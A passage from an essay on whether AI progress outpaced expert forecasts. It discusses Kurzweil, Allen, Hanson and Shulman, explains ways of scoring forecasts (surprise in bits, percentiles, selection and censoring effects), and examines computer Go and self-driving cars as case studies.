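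Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, from the same book, did worse. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019* reports that volunteers judged 12% of them true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and 52% false. Many of the failed predictions concerned virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images so convincing that the caller might as well be in the room. His predictions about software were more accurate. In 2020, a reader revisiting the 2013 grading noted that good speech recognition and translation apps for ordinary conversation had arrived only in the last few years, which was about when Kurzweil had said they would.

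Where Kurzweil was too early, the kind of error he made affects when we should expect his later predictions to come true. If his predictions come true about ten years late, his 2029 machine should arrive in 2039. If everything takes twice as long as he thought, the 30 years from 1999 become 60, and it should arrive in 2059. We can't tell the two patterns apart from the 2009 predictions, which would come true around 2019 in either case.

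### The complexity brake

In October 2011, Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves published an article in *MIT Technology Review* disputing Kurzweil's schedule for the singularity. They accepted that a singularity might happen one day, but thought it would take a very long time.

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* breaks the argument into steps. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and there are three ways to get the software. Scientists could learn how the brain works in detail, but doing so by 2045 would take a massive acceleration in neuroscience. They could copy a brain from scans, but the copy would not work unless they understood how the parts behave. Or engineers could build equivalent software from scratch, but AI research seemed far from this and was not improving exponentially.

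Allen and Greaves also argued that progress should not accelerate, because of what they called the complexity brake. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and their theories become more complicated. *Existential risk from AI* quotes their remark that breakthroughs "don't arrive when predicted". If each step is harder than the last, even exponentially growing resources may produce only steady progress. One of Hanson's readers argued similarly that the work needed to solve typical AI problems grows roughly exponentially with their size, so exponential growth in hardware could easily produce only linear progress.

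Kurzweil (2011) replied on 19 October in *Kurzweil responds*, complaining that Allen had apparently not read *The Singularity Is Near*, the 2005 book whose title Allen was parodying, and had cited only a 2001 essay. They disagreed mainly about software. Kurzweil held that the understanding needed to write it was itself growing exponentially and would be ready in time for the hardware, as AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* explains.

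Neither side measured this growth. AI Impacts objected that Allen's claims were qualitative, so even if progress was slow and there was far to go, it was hard to tell whether it would fall short by a specific date. It made a similar criticism of Kurzweil, whose argument suggests that software will develop fast but doesn't give a timescale in years. Hanson did try to measure the growth, though his percentages were crude.

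Allen and Greaves also wrote that engineers could not create the necessary software without "a scientifically deep understanding of cognition". Susskind found a similar assumption among the economists. Both assumptions require human understanding to come first, but a system that learns from data may not need it.

### The slow forecasts in late 2026

Hanson's estimate is easier to check than Shulman's because it assumes a constant pace, which implies how much progress to expect by any given year. Between 2012 and 2026, a field moving at 5 to 10% per 20 years would have covered another 3.5 to 7% of the original distance, or 14% at Cardie's rate for language. In 2012, the best demonstration Hanson saw produced a true sentence about a quarter of the time. By late 2026, language models hold conversations on almost any subject, explain their answers, write working software and prove new theorems.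 That change seems much larger than 7%, or even 14%, of the distance.

The researchers' estimates of the previous 20 years may still have been fair, but it was a mistake to expect the following years to be like them. Hanson's survey contains early signs of the change, since reports of acceleration begin in 2014 and several of them place it in the last few years. It was also misleading to extend each field's trend separately. The survey reported slow progress in language, analogy and explanation, but a single kind of system, trained on very large amounts of text, has since improved all three. The change was still not obvious to everyone as it happened. A reader who returned to Hanson's post ten years later put the advance in analogical reasoning at less than 15%.

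Shulman's forecast has not failed in the same way, since his median date is still 57 years off and nobody has yet built a machine that can do nearly everything a human can. But he chose such a late date because software was improving at about its old rate, and it has since improved much faster. Two items on Yudkowsky's list have also gone against a very late arrival. Machine learning did not plateau, and in 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the problem of predicting a protein's shape from its sequence. Kurzweil's 2029, which looked overoptimistic beside Shulman's 2083 in 2013, now looks cautious, at least for conversation.

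Still, this only weakly supports the claim that AI was already progressing faster than expected in 2011. Most of the acceleration came later, from methods that neither Watson nor Google's first cars relied on. Shulman and Hanson could have been right that the pace had not changed by 2012, even if they misjudged how long that would last.

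## The view that surprise needs recorded forecasts, and how to measure it

Brynjolfsson and McAfee thought machines had improved faster than expected, and Shulman thought progress was ordinary. Neither side could point to an expert who had written down beforehand how likely a self-driving car or a *Jeopardy!* victory was by 2011. According to a third view, the dispute therefore can't be settled, because nobody can check whether an event came sooner than experts expected unless they recorded their expectations.

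Luke Muehlhauser came close to this view in 2019, after trying to find out how well people forecast ten or more years ahead. Most of the arguments he had seen for and against long-range forecasting relied on anecdotes about old predictions that looked prescient or had failed badly. He looked for studies that had graded large collections of old forecasts, and commissioned a new one from the researchers whose methods were most transparent. He found it difficult to learn much from any of these studies.

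### Why old forecasts teach so little

The most common problem is vague wording. A 1964 forecast said that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks whether this would include a machine that only did well on IQ tests, or one that beat people at chess. If chess is enough, Deep Blue fulfilled the forecast three years early, but if the machine has to be generally intelligent, the forecast was clearly wrong.

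Even a precisely worded forecast can be hard to grade if the data are missing. A 1980 forecast said 400 cities would have passed a million inhabitants by 2000. The graders found two sources, but neither had figures for exactly that year, so they had to do some guessing.

Most old forecasts also lack probabilities. Someone who is right half the time has done badly if she claimed 90% confidence and well if she claimed 50%. Forecasters who did mention their confidence mostly used words like "possibly" and "likely", which people interpret very differently.

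Even when forecasts include probabilities, a grader needs to know how hard the questions were. Anyone can achieve perfect calibration on fair coin flips by giving heads a 50% chance each time. Muehlhauser suggests comparing the forecasters with a simple baseline, such as a poll of broadly educated people taken at the same time, or a straight line drawn through past data. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran a long study of experts' political forecasts, could use random guessing as a baseline because his questions had a fixed list of answers. If a country's borders could expand, contract or stay the same, random guessing would be right a third of the time. A question about the date of the first self-driving car has no such list, so nobody knows how well random guessing would have done.

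Forecasters also often had little reason to be careful. In many of the exercises Muehlhauser examined, the organisers seem not to have planned to check the results, and he found no evidence that anyone involved in even the most prominent ones ever did. His two remaining reasons matter less for the dispute about 2011. They concern why some forecasting methods work better than others, and whether old exercises resemble a grantmaker's own forecasts.

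Levy and Murnane's passage on the left turn has most of these faults, and no poll from 2004 shows what other educated people would have said. But discarding such evidence would be too strict. Muehlhauser himself allows that a grader can score a vague forecast if the score would be the same on every reasonable reading, and Simon's prediction that a computer would be chess champion within ten years was wrong on any reading. Loose predictions like these can show that somebody was mistaken, but they rarely show whether the mistake was remarkable.

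### Asking people what they had expected

Experts may misremember what they expected if nobody wrote it down. Before President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the probability of various outcomes. After the visits, the students tried to recall their estimates. For outcomes they believed had happened, they tended to remember higher probabilities than they had given.

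Hindsight bias makes past events look more foreseeable than they were. An engineer interviewed in 2013 about Google's cars would probably remember having half expected them, so the bias tends to favour Shulman's side of the argument. Urmson's memory may err in the other direction, and he may recall more doubt about Google's ten routes than he had at the time. Nobody knows how large either distortion is in a given interview, so researchers can't correct for them.

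### Surprise as a number

With a recorded probability, the calculation is simple. If a forecaster gave probability *p* to what then happened, her surprise is

−log<sub>2</sub> *p*

and the unit is the bit. An outcome with a probability of 50% carries one bit of surprise, the same as calling one coin toss. An outcome at 25% carries two bits, one at 5% about 4.3, and one at 1% about 6.6. The logarithm makes independent surprises add up. Two unrelated events with probabilities of 1/4 and 1/8 have a joint probability of 1/32, and their surprises of two and three bits add up to five.

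Imagine an economist who in 2004 gave a 10% chance to a car driving itself through San Francisco traffic by the end of 2010. Google's announcement would have surprised her by 3.3 bits, slightly more than a fair coin landing heads three times in a row. It would have surprised a colleague who had said 40% by only 1.3 bits. Both could truthfully have said afterwards that the car came sooner than they expected, because both had thought it would probably not arrive by then.

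A calibrated forecaster still meets surprises, and her own probabilities imply how many bits to expect. For a yes-or-no question the expected surprise is

−*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub> (1 − *p*)

which is 0.88 bits at 70%. Miles Brundage, a researcher on AI policy, published a set of AI forecasts with probabilities in early 2017 and graded them a year later in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018). Eleven had a clear enough outcome to score, and seven of those came true. By the formula above, his total surprise was 9.4 bits. Someone who had answered 50% to everything would have scored 11, so he did a little better than guessing. His own probabilities implied about 9.0 bits. He decided to trust his short-term forecasts less in future, which seems sensible given how close he came to guessing, but the numbers give little sign that he had been overconfident. His four misses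 were all advances that he had expected and that did not come in time.

A short record can make the worse forecaster look better. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, imagines a world in which a large catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year. A forecaster who correctly says 2% every year accumulates about 1.4 bits of surprise over 49 years without a catastrophe. A rival who says 0.1% accumulates less than 0.1 bits and looks better throughout. If the catastrophe comes in year 50, it adds 5.6 bits to the first forecaster's total and 10 to the rival's, so the first forecaster now has the lower total. The same could happen with a sceptic who predicts every year that AI will do nothing dramatic.

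### Early and late arrivals

Bits are awkward for dates, because the number of bits depends on how finely the forecaster divides the calendar. If she spreads her belief evenly over 20 years, each year gets 5%, and the event surprises her by 4.3 bits even if it arrives in the middle of that period. If she counts in months, the same arrival surprises her by 7.9 bits.

A better measure is the probability the forecaster had given to the event happening by the time it did. This is the percentile at which the arrival falls in her forecast. Suppose she gave a milestone a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2010, 50% by the end of 2020 and 90% by the end of 2040. An arrival at the end of 2010 would fall at the 10th percentile, and one at the end of 2020 would fall at the 50th, her median date.

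Over many milestones, a calibrated forecaster's percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100. A tenth of the milestones arrive before their 10% dates, half before their median dates, and a tenth after their 90% dates. If too many percentiles are low, the forecaster expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. If the percentiles cluster near 0 and 100, the forecasts were too confident about timing, and if they cluster near 50, the forecasts weren't confident enough.

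Suppose somebody lists 12 milestones and records a median date for each before any results come in, and ten arrive before their median dates. If the forecasts were calibrated and the milestones independent, each would have an even chance of being early, like a coin toss. Of the 4,096 ways 12 coins can fall, 79 have ten or more heads, so calibrated forecasts would produce at least ten early arrivals about 1.9% of the time. The result would therefore be fairly good evidence that the forecasters underestimated the pace of progress.

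Nobody made such a list before 2010. Watson and Google's cars became the standard examples after they had succeeded, partly because they were so striking. In a second invented case, forecasters consider 30 independent milestones and give a "5% date" for each, the date by which they think it has a 5% chance of arriving. A critic later points to two that arrived by their 5% dates. If the forecasts were calibrated and the critic had named those two in advance, the chance of both arriving that early would be 1 in 400. But the critic chose from 30 after the fact. With calibrated forecasts, the chance that none of the 30 arrives by its 5% date is 0.95<sup>30</sup>, or 21%, and the chance that exactly one does is 34%. That leaves a chance of about 45% that at least two do.

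The result depends heavily on the number of milestones that the critic could have picked.

| Milestones to pick from | Chance that at least two beat their 5% dates |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25% |
| 5 | 2.3% |
| 10 | 8.6% |
| 30 | 45% |
| 100 | 96% |

Nobody knows which row is right for 2011. Translation, speech recognition, household robots and medical diagnosis would all have made good examples if they had arrived unexpectedly soon, and a writer could add many more. It is reasonable to treat the car and Watson as a sign that experts underestimated the pace of progress if there were only five serious candidates, but not if there were 30.

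Both calculations assume that the milestones are independent, but they seldom are, because a better chip or a new learning method can bring several forward at once. Suppose the 12 milestones in the first case are really four groups of three, and each group arrives early or late together. Then at least ten can be early only if all four groups are, which has a 1 in 16 chance, or about 6%. If all 12 move together, the chance is 50%, so the 1.9% result may be due to a single lucky development.

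Correlation changes the second case in the opposite direction. If the 30 milestones are perfectly correlated, so that either all of them beat their 5% dates or none does, the chance that at least two do falls from 45% to 5%. Selection is then a weaker defense of the forecasts. But if a critic finds that only two of the 30 beat their 5% dates, the milestones were not perfectly correlated.

A calibrated forecaster can also look bad when some milestones have not yet arrived. Suppose she gives each of 40 milestones an equal chance of arriving at any time between the start of 2010 and the end of 2029. By the end of 2014, about ten have arrived, all necessarily before their median date, the end of 2019. A critic who grades only these ten will conclude that her forecasts are always too late. Once the other 30 arrive, about half of the 40 will have come after the median date, but those 30 don't yet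 have arrival dates to grade, a gap in the data called censoring.

The solution is to include the milestones that haven't arrived yet. She gave each of the 40 a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2014, so she expected ten to arrive, and ten did. For the other 30, the grader can record that the arrival date falls somewhere above the 25th percentile of her forecast. Tetlock's study had a related gap. When he published in 2005, none of his experts' 25-year forecasts had come due and only a few of the 10-year ones had, so his "long-term" results mostly covered three to five years.

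Collections of failed predictions can have the opposite fault. A prediction that a machine will do something within ten years can be proved wrong long before one that allows a century. Anyone who counts only predictions whose deadlines have passed will therefore include many from optimists and few from cautious forecasters, and may conclude that AI researchers always promise too much.

### What counts as the milestone, and who pays for it

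Brundage's grading of his own forecasts shows how much a result can depend on a forecast's wording. Under the heading of StarCraft progress via deep learning, he predicted that one of the top three programs in an annual tournament for that video game would use this kind of machine learning. Only the fourth-placed program did, so he marked himself wrong, although there had been progress on parts of the game and the heading alone could have passed as true. He also gave a 70% chance that a program would score above 120% of a human tester's score on the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, but didn't say whether he meant its average or best score. A program's best score had already passed that level in 2016, before he made the forecast. He used the average and marked that forecast wrong too.

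Adjusting for computing power made a bigger difference. Brundage extended the trend in scores across about 50 Atari games and predicted, with 80% confidence, that the best median score would be between 300% and 500% of a professional tester's by the end of 2017. A system called Ape-X reached 434%, so he marked the forecast true. But Ape-X used far more computing power than earlier programs. The best score he knew of from a system with resources like those of 2016 was 223%. Marc Bellemare, an expert on these games whom Brundage consulted, thought that three of the Atari forecasts would be false if one compared systems with equal computing power. Counting those three as false raises Brundage's total surprise from 9.4 bits to 12.6, which is worse than if he had answered 50% to everything.

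Neither verdict is wrong. Brundage had asked what score somebody would reach, so the cost of the computers doesn't matter to his question. Bellemare was thinking about how much the methods had improved. A milestone can arrive early because researchers had a better idea or because a company spent more than anyone foresaw, and the date alone doesn't show which.

Sempere reports that his colleague Misha Yagudin knows of at least five ways to turn "human-level AI" into a checkable question. One way to handle this is to ask several overlapping questions and combine the answers. This gives a better picture than any single definition, but it takes more work and some of the forecasting is rather dull.

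### Computer Go and the straight line

One of the baselines Muehlhauser recommends is extending a trend. The board game Go is a useful case to try it on because it was one of the milestones that had not arrived in 2011. American Go E-Journal's *Zen, Go bot and The Daily* (2011) quotes a newspaper's remark from that summer that computers were beating human champions at everything from chess to *Jeopardy!*, "with one notable exception".

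Go was hard for the methods that had worked in chess. A chess player has roughly 40 possible moves each turn, while a Go player can have more than 250, and a game of Go lasts far longer. It is also hard to tell who is winning halfway through, because each stone's value depends on all the others. *Go-bot, Go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) describes Monte Carlo tree search, the technique that got round these problems. The program plays random moves for both sides until the game ends, records who won, and repeats this many times. If random games after move A end in victory 73% of the time and those after move B only 54%, A is probably better. The program then runs more of its simulations on the promising moves.

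Programs improved quickly after this technique arrived around 2006, and a bet on whether they could beat one player met most of Muehlhauser's demands. In 1997 John Tromp, a researcher and good amateur Go player, offered to bet that no computer would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011. Darren Cook took the bet for $1,000, so the forecast had a date, a clear test and money behind it. Tromp won by four games to nil in 2010, so his forecast was right. He played again in January 2012, about a year after the deadline, and lost 3–1 to a program called Zen, according to *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012).

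In 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in program strength and estimated that computers would pass the best humans in about four years. Brundage, in his March 2016 essay *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, calls this one year off. A rough version of the calculation can be done with the program Zen's rank on KGS, a popular Go server. The 2012 post *Computers are very good at the game of Go* lists Zen as 1-dan in 2009, 3-dan in 2010, 4-dan in 2011 and 5-dan in 2012, a gain of four grades in three years. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* treats the highest professional grade as equal to amateur 9-dan. Zen therefore had four more grades to climb, and at the same rate would have reached that level in 2015. Some readers of the 2012 post thought a KGS 5-dan was closer to a European 3-dan, which would leave six grades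 and move the date to the middle of 2016.

AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 behind closed doors between 5 and 9 October 2015. Google Research's *AlphaGo* describes this as the first time a program beat a professional. According to the University of Alberta, AlphaGo then beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016 and Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, 3–0 in 2017.

Which of these matches fulfils a forecast of superhuman play depends on how "superhuman" is defined. Fan Hui was well below the top players, and he won two of five faster, informal games against the same program. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) chooses 2017, because a version from October 2017 won 89 of 100 games against the one that had beaten Ke Jie. If the earlier version would win more than 11% of its games against him, the later one should win more than half. If 2017 is the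 right date, Yamashita's forecast was two years off.

The experts' guesses varied much more. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut, a Go enthusiast, thought it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat humans at Go, as Smithsonian Magazine's *Google's New AI Can Beat Human Champions at the Game of Go* recalls. Feng-Hsiung Hsu, one of the builders of Deep Blue, held in *Cracking Go* (Hsu, 2007) that engineers could build a machine of world-champion strength within ten years, mainly by brute-force search. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, told *Wired* in 2014 that it might take another ten years. Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a form of poker, estimated five years at most when Brundage asked him in early 2015.

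| Forecaster | Year | Time until a program matches the best humans | Compared with the Lee Sedol match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hut | 1997 | Perhaps 100 years or more | 81 years or more too slow |
| Hsu | 2007 | Possible within 10 years | Right |
| Yamashita | 2011 | About 4 years | 1 year too fast |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | 2014 | "Eventually" | Cannot be scored |
| Coulom | 2014 | About 10 years | 8 years too slow |
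| Bowling | 2015 | 5 years at most | Right |

Without a probability, it is hard to say how surprised Coulom should have been by his eight-year error. Suppose his median was ten years and he thought the breakthrough had the same chance of coming each year until it happened. That chance would be about 7% a year, or 12% over the 22 months it took. AlphaGo would then fall at the 12th percentile of his forecast, which is early but not extraordinary. If instead he was almost certain that it would take between eight and twelve years, AlphaGo should have astonished him.

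### Was AlphaGo early?

Some observers thought in January 2016 that AlphaGo was at least a decade ahead of trend. The president of the British Go Association called its win over Fan Hui a "large, sudden jump in strength", and there was good reason to think so. According to the University of Alberta, top professionals could give the best programs before AlphaGo a three-stone head start and still win. Schaeffer and colleagues said in 2014 that progress had slowed, and they gave no date for when a program would play as well as the best humans.

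The slowdown changes the straight-line forecast considerably. An experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7-dan on KGS in January 2016, two grades higher than in 2012. At half a grade a year, a program would reach 9-dan in 2020, or in 2024 if KGS grades were two too generous. Measured against that trend, AlphaGo came four to eight years early, and Coulom's forecast of ten years looks more reasonable. Yamashita's forecast was good partly because two errors cancelled out. The improvement he was extending slowed down, and a new method then made up the lost time. Hsu was also right about the date, but he expected brute force to succeed, whereas AlphaGo relied on neural networks to choose moves and judge positions.

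Brundage thought the surprise was exaggerated. He knew of no rigorous poll of expert opinion on Go, so the claim that experts had expected another decade rested on a few selected opinions. He and others had said on Twitter, well before the result came out, that Coulom was too pessimistic. Those posts are better evidence than Bowling's five-year figure, because Brundage reported that figure from memory after he knew about AlphaGo.

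There were also warnings before DeepMind announced its win. In December 2014 a DeepMind researcher told fellow programmers about a neural network that beat an older program, GNU Go, in 97.2% of games. Yamashita replied "Incredible!" in the mailing-list thread *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014). Facebook's program, also built on a neural network, later gained two or three grades within a few months. MIT Technology Review's *How Facebook’s AI Researchers Built a Game-Changing Go Engine*, published before DeepMind's announcement, reported that human dominance of the game looked set to end. A forecaster who updated in 2015 would have been much less surprised than one who kept the 2014 guess.

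The jump is hard to measure because the records are incomplete and inconsistent. *CGOS max rating graph* (Yamashita, 2020) describes slow progress up to 2012 and a big jump in 2016, but the rating server it used was not running from 2012 to 2015, so some of the apparent jump must have happened during the gap. Sources also differ on Zen's rank in 2011. Players in the forum thread *Computers reach 5d on KGS* were discussing a 5-dan rating less than a year after August 2010, while American Go E-Journal's *Shotwell Updates Computer Coverage, Challenges Kissinger* (2011) reported 4-dan in October 2011. An error of one grade at the start moves the end of Zen's early trend by nine months and the end of the slower trend by two years.

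Brundage's best argument is about resources. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on the project, while Facebook had one or two. The program that played Fan Hui ran on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips, according to computer-go.info, and Brundage could find no earlier Go program that used more than about 36 processors. A version DeepMind tested with 48 processors and one graphics chip was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen. Adding hardware took the program from amateur to professional strength with the same algorithms.

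Hardware alone doesn't explain AlphaGo's success. Brundage himself points out that its neural networks beat every existing program even without the tree search those programs relied on. Google's heavy spending also doesn't excuse a forecaster who predicted too late a date for a computer to beat the best humans, because that forecast had to account for who would spend money on Go and when. It is a better excuse if the question was how fast the methods were improving. Answering that would have required running the older programs on a cluster the size of AlphaGo's, which Brundage thought in 2016 would be interesting to try.

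## Whether self-driving in traffic arrived early

Cars had driven themselves on busy motorways about fifteen years before Google announced its project in October 2010. Google's cars were early only if they could handle the part of driving that experts had called hard, and the older cars couldn't.

### What cars could do before Google

Ernst Dickmanns's group in Munich fitted a van with cameras, and in 1987 the van drove itself for more than 20 km on the autobahn at up to 96 km/h, according to Dickmanns's website, Dyna-Vision. It met no traffic because that stretch of road had not yet opened, according to InsideEVs. By 1994 his group and Daimler-Benz had two cars that could cope with other vehicles. Templeton writes in *Roadmap to Robocars* that one of them covered 1,000 km in heavy traffic with only occasional human help.

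In November 1995 Dickmanns's group took a car from Munich to Odense in Denmark. It steered, accelerated and braked by itself for more than 1,600 km, using black-and-white images, and at one point reached 180 km/h. According to Templeton, the computer drove 95% of the time, and its longest unbroken stretch was 158 km. Earlier that year a car from Carnegie Mellon had crossed the United States. According to Dyna-Vision, its computers steered for about 98% of more than 5,000 km, leaving about 100 km to a human, but they did not accelerate or brake.

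A motorway has no crossroads, traffic lights or pedestrians. DARPA's contests began in the desert, with even less traffic, but nobody could help the vehicles once they set off. None of the 15 finalists travelled eight miles in 2004, but five vehicles from a field of 195 teams finished the 132-mile course in 2005 (DARPA, 2014). The winner, Stanford's Stanley, took 6 hours and 53 minutes, averaging about 19 miles an hour.

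DARPA moved its 2007 contest to a former air force base in California, where the vehicles had to merge, pass, park and get through intersections. DARPA describes it as the first time autonomous vehicles had dealt with both driverless and human-driven traffic in an urban setting. Of the 89 teams that applied, 35 reached the qualifying event and six finished the 60-mile race. One vehicle nearly charged into a building and another parked itself in a house's carport, according to CBS News' *Are You Ready For Cars Driving Themselves?*.

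By the end of 2007, one kind of self-driving vehicle could drive fast in real motorway traffic with a human ready to take over, and another could drive slowly through a mock town without one. Neither had been shown to handle ordinary city streets.

### What Google's figures show

Google's cars needed some human help over their 140,000 miles. The New York Times' *Google Cars Drive Themselves, in Traffic* (2010) described the help as occasional, and Carnegie Mellon called it "only the slightest", but neither account gives the number of interventions.

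The 1,000 miles that the cars drove without any intervention are weaker evidence of reliability than they seem. If the figure refers to the ten hundred-mile routes that Google's founders had set, the team could presumably repeat a route until a run succeeded. If a car needed help at random moments, once every 25 miles on average, its chance of finishing 100 miles unaided would be e<sup>−4</sup>, or 1.8%. The team would need about 55 attempts per route, or 550 for all ten, which is at most 55,000 miles of driving. The fleet drove well over twice that distance. The cars may have been much more reliable than this, but the published figures aren't enough to establish that they were.

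A hundred miles without help was hardly a record either, since Dickmanns's car had driven 158 km (98 miles) that way in 1995. But the kind of road had changed. On a half-hour ride with the *New York Times*, a Google car merged into fast traffic on Highway 101, left the freeway, and drove through the town of Mountain View, stopping for lights and stop signs.

Before the test run, someone had driven the route to map it. The car used GPS and motion sensors to locate itself and looked up the speed limit in a database. A revolving laser on the roof measured the surroundings in every direction, and radar also detected obstacles. A video camera and new software identified traffic signals and pedestrians. Chris Urmson, the engineer at the wheel that day, counted this ability among the advances since the 2007 race. He could take over by hitting a red button, touching the brake or turning the wheel.

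He intervened twice in the half hour. One intervention, for a cyclist who ran a red light, may have been unnecessary. *Google robocar breakthrough* reports that the car's sensors had detected the cyclist and that the car would probably have avoided him.

The only accident in the 140,000 miles happened when another driver hit a stationary Google car from behind. Before the 2005 race, Thrun had told NOVA's *Cars That Drive Themselves* that a car would have to drive 20,000 or even 50,000 miles without an accident before people could think about adopting it. Google's fleet had driven farther than that, but with attentive drivers whom the company had chosen for their spotless records. Even if the cars had driven without them, the distance would have been too short for a comparison with people. Templeton suggested a target of 10 million miles between accidents, which he thought was 10 to 20 times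 better than humans manage. By that estimate, a human driver has one accident every 500,000 to 1 million miles, and would probably also have driven 140,000 miles without one.

### Whether the car avoided the hard part

Brynjolfsson and McAfee thought Google had dealt directly with the difficulty of driving. Levy and Murnane disagreed in *Dancing with Robots* (2013). They argued, as in their 2005 paper, that a computer can replace a person in a task only if it can get the necessary information in a form it can process, and if rules can express what to do with that information.

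They thought driving often fails the test of information because a driver relies on common sense. Their example is a softball that rolls into the street. A laser detects a harmless object three and a half inches across, but an experienced driver brakes because a child may be running after the ball. Google's car, they wrote, had "simplified its job" by carrying hand-edited maps of the limited number of roads where Google was testing it, and a human driver to deal with emergencies.

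David Autor, their co-author in 2003, made a similar argument in a 2014 paper, *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*. He compared the car to a train running on invisible tracks. The car could brake for a pedestrian or steer around an obstacle, but it needed its human operator if the road differed unexpectedly from the map, such as when a crossing guard had replaced a traffic light.

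Levy and Murnane's 2004 book had already made an exception for "highly structured situations", and a hand-edited map adds structure, so this defense wasn't simply made up after the event. Their softball example is less convincing, because a programmer can easily add a rule to brake for balls. The argument needs the stronger claim that drivers rely on too many such facts for engineers to list or a program to learn. Levy and Murnane mention "thousands of facts and relationships", which is a lot for a programmer to list but not obviously too many for a program to learn from millions of miles of driving.

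The maps also explain only part of the result, because a map records fixed features such as lanes and speed limits, not whether an oncoming driver is about to slow down. The left turn across traffic in the 2004 passage is hard largely because of what other drivers might do. Brynjolfsson and McAfee were right that Google's software had to assess moving traffic from its sensors, as the cars in the 2007 race had done.

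The facts of 2010 favour Levy and Murnane on the larger question of whether the car could do a driver's job. Urmson's other intervention came when the car in front stopped and began to back into a parking space, which happens on city streets every day. Google's announcement described the project as "very much in the experimental stage". The company had shown that software could handle most of what happens in city traffic, but it still employed people, at $15 an hour or more, to take over when the software couldn't cope.

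### What engineers had expected

Nobody close to the project seems to have recorded a probability that a car like Google's would exist by 2010. But Thrun talked to journalists for years before he led the project, and he gave dates for some of his forecasts.

In 2005, before the desert race, he told NOVA that there would be autonomous cars "maybe 30 years from now". Autoblog's *Battle hardened robot driven cars by 2030* (2007) reports his February 2007 prediction that robot cars could drive people around by 2030, with military versions on the battlefield by about 2015. He made the forecast closest to what Google did that December, a month after the urban race. Planetizen's *Are Driverless Cars Finally Here?* (2007) quotes him as saying it was "totally feasible" to build, within five years, a car that would work reliably in several limited domains: cruising on an expressway, crawling in a traffic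 jam, or parking itself at a mall after dropping off the driver.

Google's cars appeared less than three years into the five that Thrun had forecast. They did more than he had described, because they also drove through towns, but they did not yet drive "reliably", because Google did not trust them without a driver. By this forecast, they were on time or a little early. The comparison is not entirely fair, however, because Thrun was in a position to make his own prediction come true.

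Templeton, who had no part in the project, was more surprised. In October 2010, within days of the announcement, he wrote that Google had reached this level of driving "sooner than I and many others had predicted". He did not say when he had expected it, but he had less time to misremember than the people who gave interviews years later.

Templeton's other writing suggests a reason for the surprise. In *When can this happen?*, a page he started in 2008 and later updated, he thought robocars possible by 2020 if a president made them a national goal, as Kennedy had with the moon landing. No president did, so the forecast can't be judged right or wrong. But the page also says that none of the work had yet had "really big money behind it", and that the race teams' efforts were tiny compared with the great engineering projects of the past. Then Google, one of the richest companies in the world,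 hired leading engineers from the two best teams. Scientific American's *Hands-Off Training* called its entry "sudden and unexpected". Someone could have judged the technology correctly in 2008 and still have been surprised in 2010, because hardly anyone expected a search engine company to pay for it.

### The missed deadlines

After 2010 the forecasts became more ambitious and the results came more slowly. General Motors had already said in January 2008 that it would test driverless cars by 2015 and have them on the road around 2018. Thrun told CBS News that the goal was technically attainable, but because of regulation in many countries he wasn't confident that such cars would be in showrooms within a decade, and they weren't. In 2013 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said "you can count on one hand" the years until ordinary people could experience driverless cars, which would mean 2018 at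 the latest. IEEE Spectrum's *Your inevitable robocar future* said he would probably turn out to be right before long.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks keeps a chart of 20 such forecasts, which major executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and none of those had come true, even late, according to Brooks (2026) in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*. Ford expected to bring the technology to market in 2021. Brooks (2023) reports in *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* that Ford and Volkswagen instead shut down Argo, their joint venture, after spending $3.6 billion. In 2019 Tesla's chief executive promised a million robotaxis by 2020. Tesla started a taxi service in Austin in 2025, with 30 cars and a safety worker in the front passenger seat of each.

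These forecasts show that executives were far too optimistic, but they are a poor sample of expert opinion. Brooks collected them as examples of hype, and an executive raising money or defending a share price has good reason to name an early date. Some engineers became much more cautious. In a later essay, Brooks reported that Urmson, who had by then left Google, expected autonomous cars to be deployed around 2050 at the earliest.

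Part of the difficulty was that a safe product has to be much more reliable than a good demonstration. Suppose, generously, that Google's 2010 car needed help only once in 1,000 miles. By Templeton's figures, a human driver has an accident once in 500,000 miles or more. If only one in ten interventions prevented an accident, the car would still have had to become at least 50 times more reliable before it could safely drive without a human. As a car improves, its remaining failures also become rarer, so engineers have to drive much further to find each one.

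### Brooks's own predictions

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a list of dated predictions. He has scored it every New Year's Day since and plans to continue until 2050. In most of the entries on driving, he predicts that something will not happen before a given year.

| What Brooks predicted | Not before | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in one major US city, with fixed pick-up points and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Right. Cruise started a night-time service in San Francisco in 2022 |
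| Such taxis over a wider area in 10 major cities | 2025 | Right. Waymo was in five |
| The same in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | Open, but very likely to be right |
| Driverless taxis that stop wherever the passenger likes, within a limited area | 2032 | Disputed. Waymo offered something close to this in San Francisco in 2024 |
| Driverless taxis on every street in Greenwich Village, New York, and Cambridgeport, Massachusetts | 2035 | Open |

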